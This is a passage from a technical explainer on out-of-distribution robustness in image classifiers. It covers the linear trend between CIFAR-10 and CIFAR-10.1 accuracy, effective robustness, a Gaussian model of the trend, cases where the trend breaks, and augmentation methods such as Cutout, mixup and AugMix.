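The size of the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10.1 is fairly easy to predict, although it is hard to say why the drop occurs. For models with ordinary CIFAR-10 training, accuracy on the original test set usually predicts accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 to within a point or two. Recht and colleagues found this for a few dozen classifiers, most of them convolutional networks. Miller and colleagues found that the pattern also holds for much cruder models and for photographs from other collections. It does not hold for some kinds of image noise or for tissue samples from a new hospital, and later researchers found datasets on which models with higher accuracy on the original distribution have lower accuracy on the shifted one.

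### Three thousand models

Miller and colleagues trained many models on the same dataset, varying the architecture, training algorithm, amount of data and random seed. They tested each model on an ID test set and a shifted one, then plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, with one point per model. The study covers more than 3,000 models, 1,895 of them trained on CIFAR-10, and about 100,000 evaluations, counting those of models saved partway through training.

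The models include convolutional networks, support vector machines, random forests (which take a vote among many decision trees) and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a picture the label of the training pictures with the most similar pixels. A nearest-neighbour classifier learns no features, so one might expect it to react to a shift quite differently from a 101-layer ResNet.

Theory left plenty of room for such differences. Standard results on domain adaptation bound the gap between the two accuracies of a model $f$:

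$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \leq d(D, D')$$

Here $d$ is some measure of distance between the two distributions. AlexNet's accuracy was 13.1 points lower on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10, so $d$ must be at least 0.131, ignoring sampling error. For a model with 98.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the bound then allows any accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 from 85.3% to 100%.

The measured accuracies fall in a far narrower band. On the probit scale they lie close to a straight line, somewhat below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. The fit is usually measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. $R^2$ would be 1 if every model were exactly on the line.

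| Shifted test set | Models | $R^2$ on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| STL-10, nine shared classes | 456 | 0.995 |
| CINIC-10, ImageNet part | 949 | 0.991 |
| Artificial fog (CIFAR-10-C) | 790 | 0.990 |
| Changed brightness (CIFAR-10-C) | 519 | 0.940 |

For STL-10, Miller and colleagues blocked the answer "frog" and computed both accuracies on the nine shared classes.

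The fit for STL-10 is as good as the one for CIFAR-10.1, even though STL-10 comes from a different collection, so a linear trend does not require a test set that closely reproduces the original dataset. The trend also appears on data very different from CIFAR-10. On satellite photographs, $R^2$ is 0.984, although the OOD images come from later years and the score counts only the worst-performing region of the world. The fit is weaker for wildlife photographs from new camera positions, where $R^2$ is 0.881 for pretrained networks and 0.536 for networks trained from scratch.

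An $R^2$ of 0.995 still leaves some prediction error, and the size of that error depends on how widely the models' accuracies vary. Suppose the OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the probit scale. The typical distance from the line is then $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.04$, which is about one percentage point for a model near 85%. That is roughly the sampling error of a test set with 2,000 images, so the fit is about as close as a test set of that size allows, but it isn't precise enough to predict which of two similar models will do better on the new images.

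A few very weak models can also raise $R^2$ a lot. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from another prediction task, where $R^2$ is 0.912 but the correlation between the models' predicted and true rankings is only 0.475. A handful of models with accuracy under 40% produce most of the apparent fit. The CIFAR-10 results don't depend on such outliers to the same degree, since Recht and colleagues tested a much smaller and stronger group of classifiers and their ranking hardly changed.

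### What moves a model along the line

How a model is built and trained affects where it falls on the line, but most such choices don't move it off it. Miller and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10.2 with ridge regression on raw pixels, a classifier on random features, and ResNets.

They first varied the settings, which for the ResNets were the depth (18 to 101 layers), learning rate, momentum and weight decay, some of them over many orders of magnitude. They then tested ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data. Finally, they trained all three kinds of model on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1,000 to 40,000 images. In each experiment the models stayed on the previously fitted line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. CINIC-10 and artificial fog gave the same result.

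So if a large network stopped early and a small network trained to the end have the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, they will have about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10.2. Training on more CIFAR-10 images also improves accuracy on the shifted images, but only by as much as the improvement in CIFAR-10 accuracy would predict.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) reports a similar result for model size, using a benchmark in which changes to the images grow gradually stronger. Larger networks lost less accuracy, which could mean that size itself makes a network more robust. To test this, *CNS-Bench* used a partial correlation, which measures the correlation between two quantities after removing the part of each that a third quantity predicts. After removing the part predicted by ID accuracy, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358 in one family of networks, DeiT3. The paper concludes that better ID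 accuracy explains the larger networks' advantage. One family is a narrow basis for a general rule, but this result shows no sign of a separate benefit from size.

In 2021, Miller and colleagues turned the pattern into a conjecture that further experiments could refute. For the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, they proposed that there are two fixed numbers, a slope $a$ and an offset $b$, such that

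$$\big|\,\text{acc}_{D'}(f) - \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D(f)) + b\big)\big| \leq 0.01$$

for every model $f$ trained on CIFAR-10 alone by empirical risk minimization (ERM). ERM is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to make the average loss on the training pictures small. The outer $\Phi$ turns the predicted probit value back into an accuracy.

The conjecture is about accuracy on the whole distribution $D'$, so a single test score rarely refutes it. A fixed loss on the probit scale predicted 91.5% for DARC, the network that fitted worst in the previous section, but it scored 89.5%. Because the test set has about 2,000 pictures, DARC's true accuracy could be as high as 90.8%, within one point of the prediction.

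### Effective robustness

Because of the linear trend, higher accuracy on shifted images is only weak evidence that a method handles the shift better. Replacing ResNet-110 with Wide ResNet-28-10 raises accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 from 85.2% to 89.7% and reduces the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 accuracy from 8.3 points to 6.2. But the Wide ResNet is also more accurate on CIFAR-10, and any standard model with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy would do about as well on CIFAR-10.1.

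Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure that takes this into account. They call it effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{D'}(f) - b(\text{acc}_D(f))$$

The baseline function $b$ takes an ID accuracy and returns the OOD accuracy that the linear trend predicts. Researchers fit $b$ to standard models trained without any special technique for robustness. A model on the line has $\rho = 0$ however accurate it is. A method with effective robustness lifts a model above the line instead of just moving it up along the line, as a plain accuracy gain would.

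Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and found that most techniques meant to increase robustness gave no effective robustness on unaltered photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets. Many of the techniques had raised accuracy on some shifted test set when first published, but they had often raised accuracy on the standard test set too.

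The same problem affects comparisons between several shifted test sets. Accuracies on CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 and STL-10 all rise with ID accuracy, so they rise together, and a model that improves on all three may only have become better at classifying ordinary CIFAR-10 images. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) addresses this in language models by using partial correlations to check whether results on two OOD test sets are related after removing the effect of in-domain accuracy.

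### Why the scale of the axes matters

Effective robustness depends on the baseline, which depends on the scale of the axes. The probit scale stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.87% becomes 3. The step from 84.1% to 97.7% is therefore as big as the step from 97.7% to 99.87%. This suits classifiers because the last few errors are usually the hardest to remove.

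The best network in Recht and colleagues' 2019 study shows how much this can matter. It has 98.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 95.5% on CIFAR-10.1. Their straight line on the raw percentages predicts

$$1.69 \times 98.4 - 72.7 = 93.6\%$$

The network's measured accuracy is 1.9 points higher than predicted, which looks like a good amount of effective robustness. The prediction also falls below the confidence interval of the measured accuracy.

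On the probit scale, one can draw a line through two weaker networks, ResNet-110 (93.5% and 85.2%) and Wide ResNet-28-10 (95.9% and 89.7%), and extend it:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Probit value | CIFAR-10.1 | Probit value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 1.514 | 85.2% | 1.045 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 1.739 | 89.7% | 1.265 |
| Best network of 2019 | 98.4% | 2.144 | predicted: 95.2% | 1.660 |

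The slope is $(1.265 - 1.045)/(1.739 - 1.514) \approx 0.98$, and the best network is 0.405 to the right of the Wide ResNet. Its predicted value is $1.265 + 0.98 \times 0.405 \approx 1.66$, or about 95.2%. The excess shrinks from 1.9 points to about 0.3, well within sampling error.

This is an illustration from two points, not a proper fit. If ResNet-110 had scored one point higher on CIFAR-10.1, the prediction would be 94.3%, and if one point lower, 95.9%. But both of these values and the original prediction are above the raw line's 93.6%, and Miller and colleagues found that the probit scale fits better in general. On CIFAR-10.2, $R^2$ is 0.98 with raw percentages and rounds to 1.0 on the probit scale. Although this improvement is small, the choice of scale can move the baseline by more than a point for the most accurate models, and many claims about robustness concern differences of that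 size.

Taori and colleagues used the logit scale, $\log\big(a/(1-a)\big)$ for an accuracy $a$. It spreads out accuracies near 0 and 1 much as the probit scale does, and Miller and colleagues got equally good fits with either scale.

With a curved scale, replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses can also lift it above the line. If we replace a random tenth of ResNet-110's answers with random guesses among the ten classes, its accuracy becomes $0.9 \times 93.5 + 0.1 \times 10 = 85.2\%$ on CIFAR-10 and $0.9 \times 85.2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 77.7\%$ on CIFAR-10.1. The two-point line predicts only about 72% on CIFAR-10.1 for a model with 85.2% on CIFAR-10. The altered network therefore has an effective robustness of more than five points, even though it is less accurate than the original on both test sets.

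Miller and colleagues describe this trick as a known exception to the trend. It works because mixing in random guesses moves a model along a straight line on the raw percentages, which is a curve on the probit scale. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the modified model's OOD accuracy minus the original's. For the spoiled ResNet-110 it is $77.7 - 85.2 = -7.5$ points. A useful method should score positive on both measures.

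### A Gaussian model of the trend

Why should models as different as a ResNet and a nearest-neighbour classifier fall on one line? Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which a line must appear. It has two equally common classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and an image is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers. Images of a class scatter around a centre, which is $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other:

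$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu y;\ \sigma^2 I)$$

This means that, given the label, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu y$. The identity matrix $I$ indicates that the spread has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, with no correlation between the numbers. The shift changes the centre and the spread:

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

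The number $\alpha$ scales the original difference between the classes, and $\gamma$ scales the spread. The vector $\Delta$ has length 1 and a random direction, and $\beta$ is how far the centre moves in that direction.

The classifiers are linear. Each has a list of weights $\theta$ and answers with the sign of the weighted sum $\theta^\top x$. For a picture with label $y$, the quantity $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive when the answer is right. It follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|$, where $\|\theta\|$ is the length of $\theta$, so

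$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D(\theta)) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}$$

Putting the shifted centre and spread into the same expression gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}(\theta)) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D(\theta)) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second depends on how much the random direction $\Delta$ happens to line up with the classifier's weights. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed one, so this term is tiny. The theorem makes that precise. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

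$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}(\theta)) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D(\theta))\right| \leq \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance one accepts of an unlucky draw of $\Delta$.

If $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, the slope is 0.7. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.151, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 87.5%. The error term is small even for images as small as CIFAR-10's, which have $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it is at most 0.025, or about half a percentage point at 87.5% accuracy.

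Miller and colleagues simulated the setting with 100,000 dimensions. Linear classifiers followed the predicted line, as the theorem implies, and so did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which the theorem does not cover.

The proof assumes that $\Delta$ is independent of the classifier. An attacker who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta$ to break the trend, and pretraining on other data may give a model some information about $\Delta$.

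The theorem's line has a slope but no offset, so every model's probit value should shrink in the same proportion on CIFAR-10.1. For ResNet-110 the proportion is $1.045/1.514 = 0.69$. Applied to the other networks, it predicts 73.6% for AlexNet, which scored 68.9%, and 93.1% for the best network of 2019, which scored 95.5%. Subtracting a fixed amount from each probit value fits much better than multiplying by a fixed proportion. The numbers shouldn't be expected to agree, because real pictures come in ten classes and are not Gaussian. Still, the theorem helps to explain why the points fall on a line, though it explains less about the line's position. Recht and colleagues' model of pictures with varying difficulty produces an offset because it lets the new pictures be harder on average.

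Mania and Sra proposed a more general explanation, which is summarized in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022). It assumes that any given picture is about as likely to appear in one distribution as in the other, and that a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. If both conditions hold, the better model gets nearly everything right that the worse one does, plus some more, and it keeps its lead when the mix of pictures changes slightly. The models can work differently inside as long as the same pictures are hard for them.

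### Noise that breaks the trend

For eight of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, including fog, snow, frost and defocus blur, plotting models' accuracy on the corrupted images against their ordinary accuracy gives a fairly clean line. Others give no clear line. Isotropic Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to every value in the image, is among the worst, with an $R^2$ of 0.44.

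The Gaussian model suggests a reason. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the data vary a lot in some directions (such as overall brightness) and very little in others (such as a fine checkerboard pattern). A covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes this variation. With $\Sigma$ in place of $\sigma^2 I$, a linear classifier's ID accuracy is

$$\text{acc}_D(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right)$$

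Adding isotropic noise with variance $s^2$ changes it to

$$\text{acc}_{D'}(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta + s^2\|\theta\|^2}}\right)$$

The new term depends on the length of $\theta$, which ID accuracy alone does not determine. Two classifiers that both have $\theta^\top\mu = 1.645$ and $\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta = 1$ are both 95% accurate. Suppose the first has $\|\theta\|^2 = 1$, while the second puts large weights on directions in which photographs barely vary and has $\|\theta\|^2 = 10$. With noise of variance $s^2 = 0.2$, the first falls to 93.3% and the second to 82.9%, so no line can predict both results from their shared ID accuracy.

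If the noise covariance is proportional to the data covariance, the expression under the root is $c\,\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta$ for some constant $c$. Every classifier's probit value then shrinks by the factor $1/\sqrt{c}$, so shifted and ordinary accuracy are again linearly related on the probit scale.

Miller and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise with the covariance of CIFAR-10 images, at a similar overall strength, to the same CIFAR-10 test images and running the same models. $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that covariance matters, since little else differed between the two tests. But covariance doesn't explain all the corruptions. Many of them give straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues leave the reason open.

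This model also suggests that penalizing the length of $\theta$, as in ridge regression, can help with isotropic noise. The penalty steers training away from the second kind of classifier and should give effective robustness. On such a shift, methods that target robustness directly can improve it in ways that higher ID accuracy does not.

### Tissue samples from a new hospital

Among real-image datasets, ID accuracy most clearly fails to predict OOD accuracy on Camelyon17, where the model must decide whether a small patch from a microscope slide of a lymph node contains tumour tissue. The training slides come from three hospitals and the OOD test slides from a fourth, where the staining and imaging differ. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The fit between ID and OOD accuracy had an $R^2$ of 0.40.

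Averaging ten training runs of each model barely changed the fit ($R^2 = 0.39$), so variation between runs is not the main cause of the weak correlation. Pretraining on ImageNet made the fit worse ($R^2 = 0.05$). Random colour changes during training, designed to imitate differences in staining, raised average OOD accuracy and brought $R^2$ to 0.77, or 0.95 with averaging over runs. But all the models trained this way had high ID accuracy, so the range was too small to show whether less accurate models would follow the same line.

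The test set may be part of the problem. Its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, and patches from one slide look alike, so it has far fewer independent examples than patches. Miller and colleagues imitated this with airplanes and cats from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They picked some images of each class and filled a test set of 10,000 with altered copies. The fit was poor with very few originals ($R^2$ of 0.66) and good with hundreds (0.94). Filling the training set with copies weakened the fit far less, with an $R^2$ of 0.89 for only two originals per class.

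The ID test set can also obscure the trend. In an early version of the wildlife dataset, the training and ID test sets contained pictures from the same bursts, often of the same animal seconds apart. As a result, nearly all the pretrained models had high ID accuracy, which was a poor predictor of their accuracy on new cameras, and their points formed an almost vertical line. A later version split the pictures by date, and the trend was much clearer. CIFAR-10 also has near-duplicates across its training and test sets, but too few to disturb the line.

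### When better ID accuracy means worse OOD accuracy

If the points are scattered, ID accuracy is a poor guide to OOD accuracy. A downward slope would be worse, because the model with the best ID accuracy would then tend to have poor OOD accuracy. In principle, this can easily happen. Suppose cows usually stand on grass in the training pictures, but in the new pictures grass usually goes with sheep. Relying more on grass then raises a model's ID accuracy and lowers its OOD accuracy. Researchers call such an unreliable clue a spurious correlation.

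Earlier large studies had not reported downward slopes. Teney and colleagues suspected that those studies covered too narrow a selection of models, so they looked for downward slopes on Camelyon17. They took ten networks pretrained on the dataset with different random seeds, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer from ten random starting points for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 ordinary models.

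They then trained a second, larger group to be deliberately different from one another. Training 24 last layers at once, they added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diversity}} = \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Here $h$ is the frozen network's output for the training image $x$, and $g_i$ is the highest class score from last layer $i$. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i$ indicates which features that score is most sensitive to. The penalty is large when two layers respond to the same features, so training pushes them towards different ones.

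The ordinary models covered only a small range of ID accuracy, but for nearly every pretrained network their points sloped downwards as training went on. The diverse models extended this pattern and made it obvious. In several cases OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy and then fell, as if the models had begun to fit details useful only for the original hospitals.

When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models with ten passes of training, with all ten networks on one chart, the slope disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, like the one in an earlier study. Using ordinary training methods on five more datasets, they found some inverse correlation in four. One was Waterbirds, a partly artificial dataset in which the background, land or water, is a misleading clue to the type of bird.

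These results show that ID accuracy is not always a safe guide, but they don't overturn the trend for CIFAR-10.1 or STL-10. The objection about fixed training lengths doesn't apply there, since Miller and colleagues tested a ResNet after every pass through the training data and it stayed on the CIFAR-10.2 line. The objection about narrow selection is stronger. Different architectures trained in the ordinary way may all learn the same features, and the diversity penalty was tried on Camelyon17, not on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 models trained to disagree might scatter more widely around the line.

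### What an average can hide

Two papers from 2025 question what a good linear fit means. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the line often results from pooling different kinds of pictures. Suppose model B has better ID accuracy than model A. On four fifths of the shifted pictures, B scores 90% and A scores 80%, but on the rest, B scores 40% and A scores 60%. Overall, B leads by 80% to 76%, which is consistent with an upward line, even though B is much worse on a fifth of the pictures.

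Their method, OODSelect, searches the shifted test sets for groups of pictures on which the trend breaks down, and they report finding groups that also make sense to a human. A search through enough groups will always find some that break the trend by chance, so the result is convincing only if the groups are meaningful and the pattern also holds for models not used in the search. CIFAR-10 also seems to have such a group. Teney and colleagues cite work by Kaplun and others that identified CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of pictures on which classifiers do worse as their ID accuracy rises.

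In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) ask why ordinary training often gets the best OOD accuracy on benchmarks meant to expose spurious correlations. They argue that these benchmarks don't contain the kind of shift that harms models relying on such correlations. For example, if cows still tend to appear on grass in the new images, a model that uses grass to recognize cows will do well on both test sets, but that isn't evidence that it would do well if the association were reversed.

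This is a serious criticism of a benchmark that is supposed to test for misleading clues. It matters less for CIFAR-10.1, which was designed to differ from CIFAR-10 as little as possible, and the linear trend there still helps predict accuracy on similar collections. But the criticism limits what one can infer from the trend. Choosing a model for its ID accuracy is sensible when the new images are also web photographs, but may be a mistake when a familiar background no longer indicates the same class.

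People often have to choose a model without labels for the new pictures. One method uses how often pairs of models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. When models' ordinary and shifted accuracies fall along a line, their agreement rates tend to fall along nearly the same line. Yu and colleagues tested this method and nine others on 57 CIFAR-10 networks (19 architectures, each trained three times). They compared the predicted and true rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is exactly right and −1 when it is exactly reversed.

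| Shifted test set | Rank correlation using agreement between models |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.807 |
| CINIC-10, ImageNet part | 0.794 |
| STL-10, nine shared classes | 0.771 |

The method does well on the photographic test sets, but much less well than $R^2$ values above 0.99 would suggest. One likely reason is that the 57 networks were all fully trained with standard settings, so many of them have similar accuracies and are hard to rank. On Camelyon17, with a different group of 90 networks, the rank correlation was −0.637, so someone using the method to choose a model for a new hospital would tend to pick one of the worst.

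## Training on source images alone

The strictest approach to reducing the accuracy drop uses only the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 training images, or at most more images of the same kind. Engineers can alter the images during training or change the training objective. Several of these methods raise accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 by one to two percentage points. But they usually raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 as well, and the linear trend between the two accuracies accounts for most of the gain on CIFAR-10.1.

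Subtracting the typical loss of 0.45 from the probit of a network's CIFAR-10 accuracy, then converting the result back to an accuracy, gives a rough estimate of its expected accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. A method shows effective robustness only if the network's actual accuracy exceeds this estimate by more than sampling error, which is about ±1.2 percentage points for 2,000 images.

### Cutout

Cutout, which Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor introduced in 2017, blanks out a randomly placed square in each training picture and keeps the label. On CIFAR-10 the square is usually 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the picture if it falls wholly inside. A different part is missing each time the picture is used, so the network can't rely only on the most telling part, such as a cat's face. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that Cutout makes a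 network learn more of the information in each picture. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, Cutout raised ordinary test accuracy from 95.16% to 96.05%. CutMix, which fills the gap with a patch from another picture and mixes the two labels, raised it to 96.29%.

Recht and colleagues tested two kinds of network with and without Cutout:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, with 95% interval | Expected on CIFAR-10.1 |
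|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake | 97.0% | 91.4% (90.1 to 92.6) | 92.4% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% (91.8 to 94.0) | 92.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% (88.3 to 91.0) | 90.1% |
| Wide ResNet with Cutout | 97.0% | 92.0% (90.7 to 93.1) | 92.4% |

On the Shake-Shake network, Cutout adds only 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 but about 1.5 on CIFAR-10.1. On the Wide ResNet, it adds about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-10.1. Recht and colleagues single out Cutout as a technique that consistently helps more on CIFAR-10.1.

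All four networks classified the same pictures, so the effect of Cutout is better judged by counting the pictures that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. Checking whether the intervals with and without Cutout overlap, as they do for both networks, is too crude. The Shake-Shake gain is about 30 pictures out of 2,021. The two Shake-Shake networks made roughly 174 and 141 errors. If they had no errors in common, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 35 pictures. If they shared 80 errors, the limit would be about 24. Networks of this kind share many errors, so the gain is probably not due only to the choice of test pictures. The Wide ResNet gain is about 45 pictures, which exceeds the limit of about 38 that would apply if its two networks shared no errors.

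However, a real gain in accuracy need not be a gain in effective robustness. For the Wide ResNet, the improvement on CIFAR-10 predicts a gain of about 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1, which accounts for all of the measured gain. For the Shake-Shake network, it predicts only a quarter of a point, leaving more than a point unexplained. But the plain Shake-Shake network does one point worse than expected, while the version with Cutout does 0.4 points better, so part of the apparent benefit may come from a baseline that scored low by chance. A wider Shake-Shake network without Cutout has the same 97.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and scores 91.9% on CIFAR-10.1. The study also lists only one accuracy for each network, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

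### Mixup

Mixup blends two training pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\bar{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \bar{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

Each label $y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. A small $\alpha$ gives mostly values near 0 or 1, so one picture dominates, while a large $\alpha$ gives values near one half. If a cat picture has weight $\lambda = 0.7$ and a dog picture has weight 0.3, the target is 70% cat and 30% dog, and the loss is $-0.7\log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3\log p_{\text{dog}}$. Mixup discourages sudden changes in the network's output between training pictures, which might help when a new picture falls between them.

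Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, point out a difficulty. Strongly blended pictures look unlike the test pictures, so the best $\alpha$ for mixup is usually small, around 0.2, and the network then sees only lightly blended pictures. Their own method keeps the clean picture in the loss as well:

$$\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \eta\,\ell\big(f(\bar{x}), \bar{y}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $\eta$, normally 1, sets the weight of the blended picture. When the clean picture is also used, the best $\alpha$ rises to 10 or 20, so most blends are close to half and half.

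They trained a Wide ResNet with each method and averaged the results over five random seeds. Their comparison also includes AugMix, which distorts pictures in several ways at once; spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input; and an ensemble that averages the predictions of five networks.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Expected on CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-10-C |
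|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 90.7% | 90.6% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Mixup | 97.0% | 91.3% | 92.4% | 86.6% | 81.7% |
| RegMixup | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.4% | 88.1% | 83.1% |
| AugMix | 96.4% | 91.6% | 91.1% | 85.9% | 90.0% |
| Spectral normalisation | 96.2% | 91.0% | 90.8% | 84.7% | 76.6% |
| Ensemble of five | 96.8% | 92.2% | 91.8% | 85.6% | 78.3% |

RegMixup has the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on both reproductions, where it beats ordinary training by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-10.2. This makes it a useful method, since it takes only about 1.5 times as long to train. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is slightly below what its CIFAR-10 accuracy predicts, and mixup's is about a point below. None of the six methods differs from its expected accuracy by more than sampling error. With a ResNet-50 in place of the Wide ResNet, ordinary training, mixup and RegMixup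 score 88.6%, 90.0% and 91.6% on CIFAR-10.1, against expected values of 88.8%, 90.4% and 91.8%.

### AutoAugment and AugMix

Ordinary CIFAR-10 training already shifts and mirrors the images at random. AutoAugment adds operations such as rotation and colour changes, and uses an automatic search to choose probabilities and strengths that give high validation accuracy. RandAugment skips the search and applies $N$ operations, drawn at random from a fixed list, at a common strength $M$. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) uses a list of sixteen operations with $N = 3$ and $M = 5$. All these methods add variation to the training images in the hope that less of the variation at test time will be new to the network.

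The best CIFAR-10 network in Recht and colleagues' 2019 study, a PyramidNet trained with AutoAugment, had exactly the CIFAR-10.1 accuracy expected from its CIFAR-10 accuracy, given the linear trend across the study's models. AutoAugment may well have improved the network's accuracy on both test sets, but there is no sign that it raised CIFAR-10.1 accuracy above that trend.

AugMix uses the same kind of operations but combines them differently. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, describe the procedure. Three chains, each of one to three random operations, distort separate copies of a picture $x$. AugMix then averages the results $c_1(x), c_2(x), c_3(x)$ with random weights $w_i$ and blends that average with the original:

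$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

The blend $m$ is random too. Making two such copies, $x'$ and $x''$, the training step minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\text{JS}\big(f(x), f(x'), f(x'')\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a fixed weight, and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the three lists of predicted probabilities differ. It is zero when they are identical, so the second term trains the network to make the same predictions for a picture and its distorted copies.

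AugMix greatly reduces error on computed corruptions. *AugMix* (2019) reports that a Wide ResNet's average error on CIFAR-10-C was 26.9% with standard training, 26.8% with Cutout, 27.1% with CutMix, 23.9% with AutoAugment, 22.3% with mixup and 11.2% with AugMix. Cutout did slightly worse than standard training on the two other architectures in the comparison.

AugMix has helped much less on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10-C. When Wang and colleagues added it to the training of a ResNeXt, another convolutional network, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 89.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 95.6% to 96.3% on CIFAR-10, but stayed at 88.9% on CIFAR-10.1. Pinto and colleagues found that AugMix added 0.9 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 13.4 points on CIFAR-10-C in the same experiment. They suggest that AugMix's operations, though not identical to the test corruptions, resemble them enough to help with artificial changes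 in particular.

Wang and colleagues' own method, AugMax, chooses the mixing weights to make the image as hard as possible for the network. It reached 96.4% on CIFAR-10 and 90.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The expected CIFAR-10.1 accuracy for a network with that CIFAR-10 score is 91.1%, so AugMax, too, shows no effective robustness on this test set. AugMax also changes the network's normalisation layers, so comparing it with AugMix doesn't isolate the effect of the harder images.

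Cutout improves accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 but has no effect on CIFAR-10-C, while AugMix greatly improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and barely affects it on CIFAR-10.1. Comparing the two methods on corrupted images therefore gives very little information about how they compare on new photographs.

### The dispute over computed corruptions

Researchers have debated whether this holds generally, mostly for ImageNet. Computed corruptions are easy to make, so it would be convenient if robustness to them implied robustness to natural changes.

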